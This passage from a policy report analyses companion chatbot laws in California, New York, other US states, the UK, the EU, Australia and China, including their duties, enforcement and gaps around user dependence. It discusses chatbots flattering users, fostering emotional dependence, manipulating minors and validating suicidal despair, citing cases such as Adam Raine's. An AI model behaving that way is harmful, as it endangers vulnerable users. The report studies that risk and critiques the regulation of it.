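Italy's regulator had to address its concerns about Replika through a personal data law, but New York and California have since passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. Both apply whether or not anyone has been hurt and whether or not a chatbot counts as a product. But they require fairly little of companies. The main duties are to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service and to remind some users that they are talking to a machine.

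### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

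The duties fall on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users in California. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts
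- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027.

The hypothetical student would have gained almost nothing from this. She was an adult who knew that ChatGPT was software, so OpenAI would not have owed her any reminders. The suicide protocol would have made no difference to her unless she mentioned suicide or self-harm.

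Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation of California's companion chatbot law can sue. They can obtain an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. California's 2018 law requiring bots to identify themselves gave individuals no such right, as National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) points out.

SB 243 does not define a violation. Suppose an operator knows that a boy is 15 and fails to send him a required reminder on 100 nights. If each missed reminder is a violation, he could claim at least $100,000, but if the whole failure is one violation, the minimum is $1,000. Either way, he would have to show that the missing reminders injured him, which could be as difficult as proving causation in a negligence case.

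### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of the purpose it is sold for. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably covers some general chatbots, because a system needs only to remember past interactions and be able to meet a user's social needs when prompted. ChatGPT can do both, and the exclusion for productivity tools is unlikely to exempt it, since many people also confide in it.

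Before Newsom signed the bill, lawyers at Crowell warned that it might cover ordinary virtual assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, expecting some cases to depend on subjective judgements, such as whether repeated interactions count as "sustained".

The best evidence of OpenAI's own view is its support for a second California law, SB 1119, which uses the same definition. In an August 2026 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2026) described how ChatGPT already provided many of the bill's protections and said that legislators had tried to keep useful features while promoting "a safe, age-appropriate ChatGPT experience". OpenAI would have had little reason to write this if it thought ChatGPT was outside the definition. However, the letter is not a legal admission, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT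 meets the definition.

### New York's narrower definition

New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines such a system as one that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT mostly waits for users to raise their feelings. It could also rely on the exemption for tools primarily designed and marketed for purposes such as research, since the student's late-night conversations would not change ChatGPT's primary design.

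Where New York's law applies, it gives adults more reminders than California's does. Operators must tell every user that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services.

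New York's law gives users no right to sue. The attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

### What the annual reports will count

In California, chatbot operators will report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from these reports.

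The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more people used the chatbot, because the operator's detector became more sensitive, or because users were more distressed. It would also be the same whether 100 people each received one referral or one person received 100. The referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would have looked, in an annual report, like evidence that a safeguard was working.

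SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which seems closer to a wellbeing evaluation. However, the law limits the reports to the referral count and the protocols, so operators don't have to publish how many users their methods identified, how often the methods were wrong, or what happened to users afterwards.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The second figure would have been especially useful because it reflects the chatbot's behaviour as well as its users' distress. The California Assembly's analysis describes another requirement, for independent audits with a public summary. The final law contains none of these requirements.

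Even the earlier version would have counted only events. If a user receives a referral in March and stops using the chatbot in April, she may have found help, switched to another app or died. An operator would have to follow up with a sample of such users to find out, and neither state requires this.

### The case for and against simple protocols

Simple rules have advantages. New York's took effect within six months of becoming law. Small companies can afford to follow simple rules, and an investigator can check for a crisis referral by opening an account and typing a message. The state doesn't need expert evidence about what made a user ill. Some people who see a crisis number will presumably call it, though no one can identify them from the total.

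The main objection is that a company might comply by adding a pop-up. California's law requires more than that, because an operator must maintain a protocol "for preventing" content that encourages self-harm. An operator that displayed a hotline number above such content would have a hard time arguing that its protocol met this description. But the law sets no minimum success rate, so a company whose safeguard worked in short conversations and failed in long ones could argue that it had maintained its protocol throughout.

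Dependence is a bigger gap, because it can grow for months without triggering a suicide protocol.

### Whether reminders and disclosures work

No published trial appears to have tested the reminders these laws require, but there is some indirect evidence about disclosure. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but the warmer versions still made them more attached. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

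Telling users that a chatbot is a machine can correct the belief that it is a person. That could have mattered to Sewell Setzer, whose mother alleged that he believed characters who claimed to be real. But people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, so disclosure alone is unlikely to prevent dependence.

Nobody in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged close to three hours a day, so a break reminder after three hours would probably reach only a small group of users, though they may be the ones who most need it. Neither state defines a "continuing" interaction, so someone who talked to a chatbot for five hours a day in two equal sittings might never see a reminder.

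Reminders may also hurt a lonely person who has just confided in a chatbot, by pointing out that it isn't human. An operator could test this by randomly assigning consenting users to reminders after one, two or three hours, then comparing their loneliness and chatbot use some months later. Neither law requires such a study, though it would comply with both.

### From a vetoed bill to Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom worried that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. His objection had some force, because almost any capable chatbot could foreseeably produce a harmful reply.

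KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media, apparently AB 1064. The two organisations then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the combined measure would prevent manipulation through emotional dependency.

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law had broad support, including from OpenAI. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1. It also repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, so there appears to be a six-month gap in which neither those rules nor the delayed duties apply.

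The new rules address researchers' concerns about long use much more directly. The text published by CalMatters (2026) limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, flattering children excessively or discouraging breaks. These rules would have addressed much of the student's experience, but she was an adult. They would have covered her only if OpenAI had chosen to apply the children's protections to everyone, which the law allows as an alternative to determining users' ages.

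The law also generally requires operators to turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with looser rules for users aged 16 and 17. This could make a chatbot less personal, and perhaps less likely to foster dependence. OpenAI argued in its letter that memory helps ChatGPT recognise "concerning patterns". The law partly addresses this by letting operators use information necessary for a child's safety.

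Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must assess the risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The harms it must consider include "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". A company might argue that "a reasonable child" excludes unusually vulnerable children, who may be at the greatest risk. A better reading is that the phrase can include children who are lonely or depressed.

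The assessment must summarise "any evaluation" of each harm and describe the methods. If an operator relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it did no other tests. OpenAI might therefore be able to use only MentalHealthBench and explain why, without tracking any real child's use over a month. An earlier version of the bill required an assessment every year, including the likelihood of harm to child users. That would have made it harder for a company to ignore what had happened since release.

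The final law does require operators to test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features, first by 2028 and then every two years. Operators could also ask these participants about sleep, loneliness and friendships, but the law doesn't require it.

Independent audits begin by 2029 and recur at least every two years. The auditor must describe the tests an operator used to check whether its safeguards worked. For a safeguard against dependence, a good auditor might ask for evidence from several months of use, but an operator could instead offer tests of its chatbot's replies, which the law does not expressly rule out as insufficient. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many that make specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

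Only public prosecutors can enforce the assessment and audit duties. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

Children and their parents can sue over some of the other duties, including the crisis protocol, time limits and restrictions on what the chatbot may say. They must prove actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". They also lose the $1,000 minimum in damages that SB 243 sets for breaches of its own rules for minors.

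Legislators also dropped a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which would have been very close to a statutory duty of care. The final version doesn't mention punitive damages, which an earlier one allowed. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

### New York's second law

On October 28, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, aimed at "unsafe AI companion features". According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law prohibits companies from offering 12 categories of such features to minors or to users whose age they have not checked. It applies to nearly any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation. Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics,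 so ChatGPT is almost certainly covered.

Reports give different dates for when New York's child chatbot law takes effect. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, gives January 1, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the attorney general's new unit will enforce the rules from June 2027. The January date may come from New York's separate law on AI developers.

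The table applies the five questions to the four laws.

| Question | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York's first law | New York's second law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | The same operators, mainly those that admit children | Operators of chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | Operators of most conversational chatbots |
| What triggers it? | Offering the chatbot; for minors' rules, knowing the user is a minor | Offering the chatbot, or releasing a substantial update | Offering the chatbot | Offering an unsafe feature to a minor or a user of unchecked age |
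| What must they measure? | Crisis referrals | Risks before release, and whether people can use the safety features | Nothing over time | No known requirement |
| What does a breach cost? | At least $1,000 per violation, paid to the injured person | Up to $15,000 per child in penalties, plus damages for harmed children | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| What is the main exemption? | Bots used only for tasks such as productivity | The same, plus some educational and workplace chatbots | Tools primarily designed and marketed for tasks such as research | Some single-purpose bots |

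### Laws in other states

Ten other states passed similar laws in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that all of them combine a few protections for everyone, usually disclosure and a suicide protocol, with extra rules for minors. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions, which cover publicly available services that primarily simulate human conversation, even if they were not designed for companionship.

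Several of these laws restrict manipulation. Washington's prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for gifts to maintain the relationship, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also lists Washington's law as covering sycophancy. Oregon's law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence on a minor. That would cover a chatbot that claims it can't live without a teenager, but a chatbot can make a teenager dependent on it without claiming to need them.

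Oregon also lets people sue for fixed damages, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes.

According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors, every three hours. If companies follow each state's minimum and share their data, researchers could compare similar users in states with different requirements.

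None of the ten laws appears to require companies to measure dependence. Future laws may also leave out important products. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Congress, the president and free speech

The most restrictive well-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to check users' ages and remind all users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. It has not become law.

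Other bills have advanced further. In June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes its future as unclear because the Senate has its own versions. A Senate committee later advanced four rival bills, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. According to Gluck and Fryc, the House bill includes a notice every three hours, so enacting it would extend an untested reminder nationwide.

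Congress could also override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but it also called for a federal law that would override many of them, though not those protecting children. If Congress followed this plan, Adam's Law would probably be safe, but New York's reminders for adults might not be. Without those reminders, the student would lose one of the few protections these laws offer people her age.

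Companies could also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, but no court appears to have decided such a challenge in either state. The closest dispute is over California's law requiring mental health warnings on social media. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, the trade group NetChoice argues that the state can't force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

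A required notice that a chatbot is a machine should be easier to defend, because courts give states more latitude to require disclosure of plain facts in commerce. Adam's Law is more open to challenge where it restricts a chatbot's flattery or its claims to understand a child, because those rules concern what the chatbot writes. A court would have to consider whether chatbot output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*.

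### Enforcement so far

No penalty or judgment appears to have been reported under New York's first law or SB 243. SB 243 is less than a year old, and most of the early ChatGPT suits concern harm that occurred before it took effect. A family suing over a recent death in California could add an SB 243 claim to its other claims, because the law leaves other legal duties in place. The $1,000 minimum would add little to a large award, but the family could also seek an injunction.

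New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her enforcement unit only in November 2026.

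## Risk assessment under the UK Online Safety Act and EU law

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to assess a new chatbot's risks before offering it to children in California. Britain and the European Union already require many online services to assess their risks, including risks to adults. But the British duty is mainly about illegal content and does not apply to some companion chatbots. The European duty covers mental wellbeing but applies only to very large services.

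### How a British assessment works

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers user-to-user services, where people share content with one another, and search services. Section 9, in the part of the Act headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires user-to-user services to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content. Search services have a similar duty. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces both. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026) sets out four steps:

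1. Identify the harms. The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom groups into 18 kinds of content. One is content that encourages or assists suicide or serious self-harm. The company considers each kind separately and checks which of its own features Ofcom associates with it.
2. Judge the risk. The company estimates how likely each kind of content is to appear and how badly it could hurt people, then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. A severe harm can justify a medium or high rating even if it would affect few users.
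3. Reduce the risk and record the result. The company chooses safety measures, either from Ofcom's codes of practice or of its own devising, and keeps a written record of its evidence and reasons.
4. Monitor and review. The company checks whether the measures work. Ofcom recommends a full review at least every 12 months.

A company must also carry out a new assessment before making any significant change to its service's design or operation. Ofcom's examples come mostly from social media, such as a new machine-learning model in a system that recommends posts. A change that materially affects a vulnerable group is also very likely to count as significant. A company that wanted to give its companion characters a longer memory might therefore have to reassess first, if the change could affect the risk from illegal content.

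Every company must consider the evidence it already holds, including complaints, data about its users and lessons from past incidents. Ofcom expects services with more than 7 million UK users to also consider evidence such as product tests, outside experts' views or research with users. A six-month study of heavy users would qualify, but so would many cheaper kinds of evidence.

### Which harms count

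The Act recognises both psychological and physical harm, but this assessment covers only harm that comes from illegal content or from someone using the service to commit a crime. Suppose the invented student lived in Manchester, and ChatGPT agreed with her every night for months, but none of its replies were illegal. OpenAI could accurately rate the risk from all 18 kinds of content without considering whether its users were becoming dependent.

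Even suicide content can be hard to classify, because encouraging suicide is a crime under English law only if the person intends to encourage it. For content from an automated tool, the relevant state of mind under the Online Safety Act is that of whoever can be assumed to control the tool. Someone who builds a character to push strangers towards self-harm plainly has the intent, but OpenAI does not, so a reply from its chatbot that validates a user's despair could be very dangerous without clearly being illegal. The plaintiffs in California face a similar problem with that state's law on aiding suicide.

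The Act protects children more broadly than adults. A service that children are likely to use needs a second assessment, which covers content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, whether or not it is criminal. The company must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay, the Act's own example. Ending each chatbot reply with another question could also be such a feature. This duty, which covers only children, is the closest the Act comes to requiring companies to consider compulsive use.

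### The chatbots the Act missed

Ofcom first explained how the Act applies to chatbots in an open letter in November 2024. It was responding to incidents including Sewell Setzer's death and chatbots that imitated dead children, according to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*. Ofcom reminded user-to-user and search services that they would have to assess and reduce risks and make it easy for users to report harmful material.

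That left out chatbots that were neither kind of service. A year later, Ofcom admitted that products such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, as MLex reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) then stated that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with it and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

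Under these conditions, the Act is more likely to cover a general chatbot than a companion, the reverse of New York's first law. ChatGPT can search the web, which makes at least part of it a search service. A companion app that only remembers its user and talks to her in private could meet all three conditions and fall outside the Act. Character.AI, however, looks like a user-to-user service because it let users share the characters they made.

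The Act may also cover ChatGPT only in part. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's statement about Grok, xAI's chatbot, that images and videos a chatbot creates "without it searching the internet are not generally in scope". If the same reasoning applies to text, the Act might cover an answer about train times that ChatGPT found by searching the web, but not the student's late-night conversations, which drew only on the model.

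Despite the gap, the government's technology department, DSIT, said in July 2026 that the Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most (*Growing up in the online world*, 2026). Eight in ten British children now use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some in both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom published these findings in November, on the same day as *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), its discussion paper on companion chatbots.

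### Ofcom's action against a companion service

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which provides AI companion characters. Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* identifies the service as Joi.com.

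The investigation is about whether Novi used effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. It does not concern attachment or mental health. Italy's regulator also relied heavily on age checks in its case against Replika.

In the same month, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in early February not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app. The same model could produce the same image in both places, but only X was clearly a service that Ofcom could regulate.

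### The government's attempt to close the gap

Ministers responded with an amendment to a crime bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), they acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to AI services. They wanted a power to fix this through regulations so that they could consult on the details first. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026. It "only lays the groundwork", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), because chatbot companies have no new duties until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them.

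On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers will put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Until the regulations take effect, the Act does not require a company to assess the risks of a chatbot that falls outside it.

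The regulations won't cover dependence either. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit priority offences. When the culture department notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, "often for hours at a time", it is explaining why illegal content is hard to find. A companion that fostered dependence through legal conversation could easily pass the new assessment.

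The government has a separate plan for dependence in children. In its July paper, the technology department called emotional attachment to chatbots a "novel harm" and said it would require chatbots to give under-18s regular breaks. An expert panel will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. The department also plans to keep children away from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Of the people who answered its full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship.

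The panel faces the same lack of evidence as the American states that require reminders, but ministers could commission a trial. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, is already funding studies of how Britain's ban on social media for under-16s affects mental health, with tens of thousands of teenagers taking part. A similarly designed study could compare break intervals before ministers chose one.

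### The EU's duty to assess risks to mental wellbeing

The EU's Digital Services Act defines risk more broadly than the UK Act. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning and use of their services. These include "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the harm does not have to come from illegal content. The student's depression would therefore be relevant under the EU law, though it is not under the British one. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

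The EU risk assessment duty begins only after the European Commission designates a service as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Any later designation would appear on the Commission's public list of designated services.

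A designation limited to search would raise the same difficulty as in Britain. OpenAI could argue that it had to assess only the answers that draw on the web. The Commission could reply that Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and that users move between searching and confiding in a single conversation. The Commission's reading better fits how people use ChatGPT, but the wording does not settle the question. Most specialist companion apps are far too small for Article 34 to apply.

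A chatbot built into a large platform is easier to regulate under EU law. In January 2026 the Commission opened its own investigation into X over Grok. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, including serious consequences for mental wellbeing, and whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before the launch. The Commission was mainly concerned about sexualised images. In 2024 it questioned Microsoft about the AI features in Bing because of concerns about false information and elections. Neither inquiry was about users becoming attached to a chatbot.

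A case against TikTok shows what Article 34 could require. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards could be addictive, and it did not have to prove that they had harmed anyone. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later agreed never to bring it back to the EU.

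In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users' wellbeing. It criticised the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. OpenAI presumably holds the same kind of data about ChatGPT. If the Commission's reasoning is upheld, a designated chatbot company would probably have to examine overnight use for its assessment to be complete. However, hours of use are only an indirect measure of mental health, and Article 34 does not explicitly require companies to ask users about theirs.

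### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots of any size. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or social or economic situation.

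A company can break the first ban without intending harm, because a manipulative technique need only have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Act's recitals also mention harms that may be "accumulated over time", so the Act fits cases of slow decline much better than most of the laws described so far.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count psychological harm as significant if it is serious enough, and advise regulators to consider how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. One example is a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent, which can have results including suicidal behaviour. Under the guidelines, a companion may still have human-like features without breaking the law.

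The student's case would probably fall between these two examples. A regulator would have to show that ChatGPT's agreeableness was a manipulative technique and not just a flaw in its manner. It would then have to link that technique to decisions she made, such as skipping classes, and those decisions to her illness. The second ban might be no easier to use. Long-term depression can count as a disability, but loneliness is not obviously a "social situation" in the Act's sense, since its recitals give extreme poverty as an example.

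The ban does not require a company to assess anything, but a company that wanted to be sure its companion did no significant harm over time would need some long-term evidence about its users.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names four risks that its signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation category is about targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it doesn't cover harm to an individual, such as a student who stops seeing her friends.

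Incident reports may be more useful to a regulator. Under the code, a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A developer that learned of a suicide linked to its model might therefore have to tell the Commission. However, such reports would reveal acute cases much more readily than gradual ones.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to owe new duties under it for some years. In November 2025 the Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions,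 unless parents consent, but its resolution has no legal force.

If the new law regulated addictive design directly, it could cover the small companion apps that Article 34 doesn't cover and avoid the AI Act's hardest question, which is whether a technique was manipulative.

### Australia's codes and notices

Australia has gone further than Britain in regulating companion chatbots. Since March 2026 its industry codes have required them to check users' ages before giving access to restricted material, including sexual content and content about self-harm. In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner also sent legal notices to Character Technologies and three other companion companies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and from content about suicide and self-harm. A company that ignores such a notice can face penalties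 of up to 825,000 Australian dollars a day. Like the Federal Trade Commission's orders, the notices don't require companies to do any research.

### Can companies be trusted to assess themselves?

Companies write these assessments of their own products, so they have an incentive to conclude that the products are safe. British law does relatively little to counter this. Only the largest or most significant services must publish a summary and send Ofcom a full copy. Companies may use an outside audit as evidence, but they don't have to. A company that adopts every applicable measure in Ofcom's codes also counts as having met the related safety duties, even if its assessment reveals risks that the measures don't remove. Ofcom encourages companies to do more about those risks, but they have little legal reason to.

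Ofcom's investigative powers are stronger. It can demand a company's records, require an expert's report at the company's expense and fine a company whose assessment is inadequate. An assessment may also be inadequate if it leaves out relevant research the company already holds, including unfavourable results, but this doesn't require the company to do new research.

EU law has more checks on companies' risk assessments than the UK Act. A very large service must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results along with its assessment. Auditors paid by a company may hesitate to criticise it, and they may accept a superficial account of users' dependence on a chatbot if the industry has no standard way to measure it. The TikTok cases are more reassuring, because the Commission rejected the company's own view of its risks.

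Access for outside researchers could be the most valuable check. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from very large services to study systemic risks. A university team could ask for anonymised records of how individual people's use changed over a year, which nearly all the chatbot studies described earlier lack. However, a chatbot company has to provide this data only for a service the Commission has designated as very large. Britain passed a law in 2025 that lets ministers set up a similar system.

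Fines for poor risk assessments have so far been small compared with the maximums. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In March 2026 it fined the message board 4chan £520,000, but only £50,000 of that was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content. Most of the rest was for missing age checks. In September it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and none of it was for a poor risk assessment.

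4chan is a small company, so its fine is a poor guide to what OpenAI might pay. But a company deciding where to spend its money can still see that regulators punish a missing age check more heavily than a missing risk assessment, and that nobody appears to have paid anything for underestimating dependence on a chatbot.

### The five questions

| Question | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | AI Act's manipulation ban |
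|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | User-to-user and search services | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large | Companies that supply or use the AI system |
| What triggers it? | Running the service, or planning a significant change | Designation, or planning a feature with a critical impact | A banned technique that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
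| What must they measure over time? | Whether safety measures reduce the risk from illegal content | Risks to mental wellbeing, every year, by a method the company chooses | Nothing |
| What is the maximum fine? | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | 6% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| What is the best defence? | The chatbot is outside the Act, or its replies were legal | The service is too small, or the conversations are not part of it | The technique was not manipulative, or did not cause the harm |

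The fines go to public funds. A user seeking compensation would usually have to bring her own claim, for example under the Product Liability Directive.

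## China's rules on human-like chatbots

On 15 July 2026, China began requiring companies to look out for dependence in individual chatbot users, including adults, under its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. None of the laws described so far clearly does this. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final rules with four other agencies, including the police ministry, on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, is a complete Japanese translation.

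*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that China already limits how long minors can play video games and that its policy experts often cite Garcia's case against Character Technologies. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which more than a fifth said they wanted AI as their only conversation partner. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused that preference.

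The Measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public in China "sustained" emotional interaction. Study aids, work assistants and customer service bots are exempt unless they also offer such interaction. If the invented student lived in Shanghai and used Doubao, ByteDance's general chatbot, her homework sessions would be exempt, but her long nightly conversations about her worries probably would not be.

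### From the draft to the final rules

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Dependence | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of addiction | Be able to warn of over-dependence, and show a pop-up on finding signs of it |
| Risk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the user's guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
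| Who must name a contact | Minors and older people | Every user |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other human-like services under age 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and prominent warnings |
| Training on conversations | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
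| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

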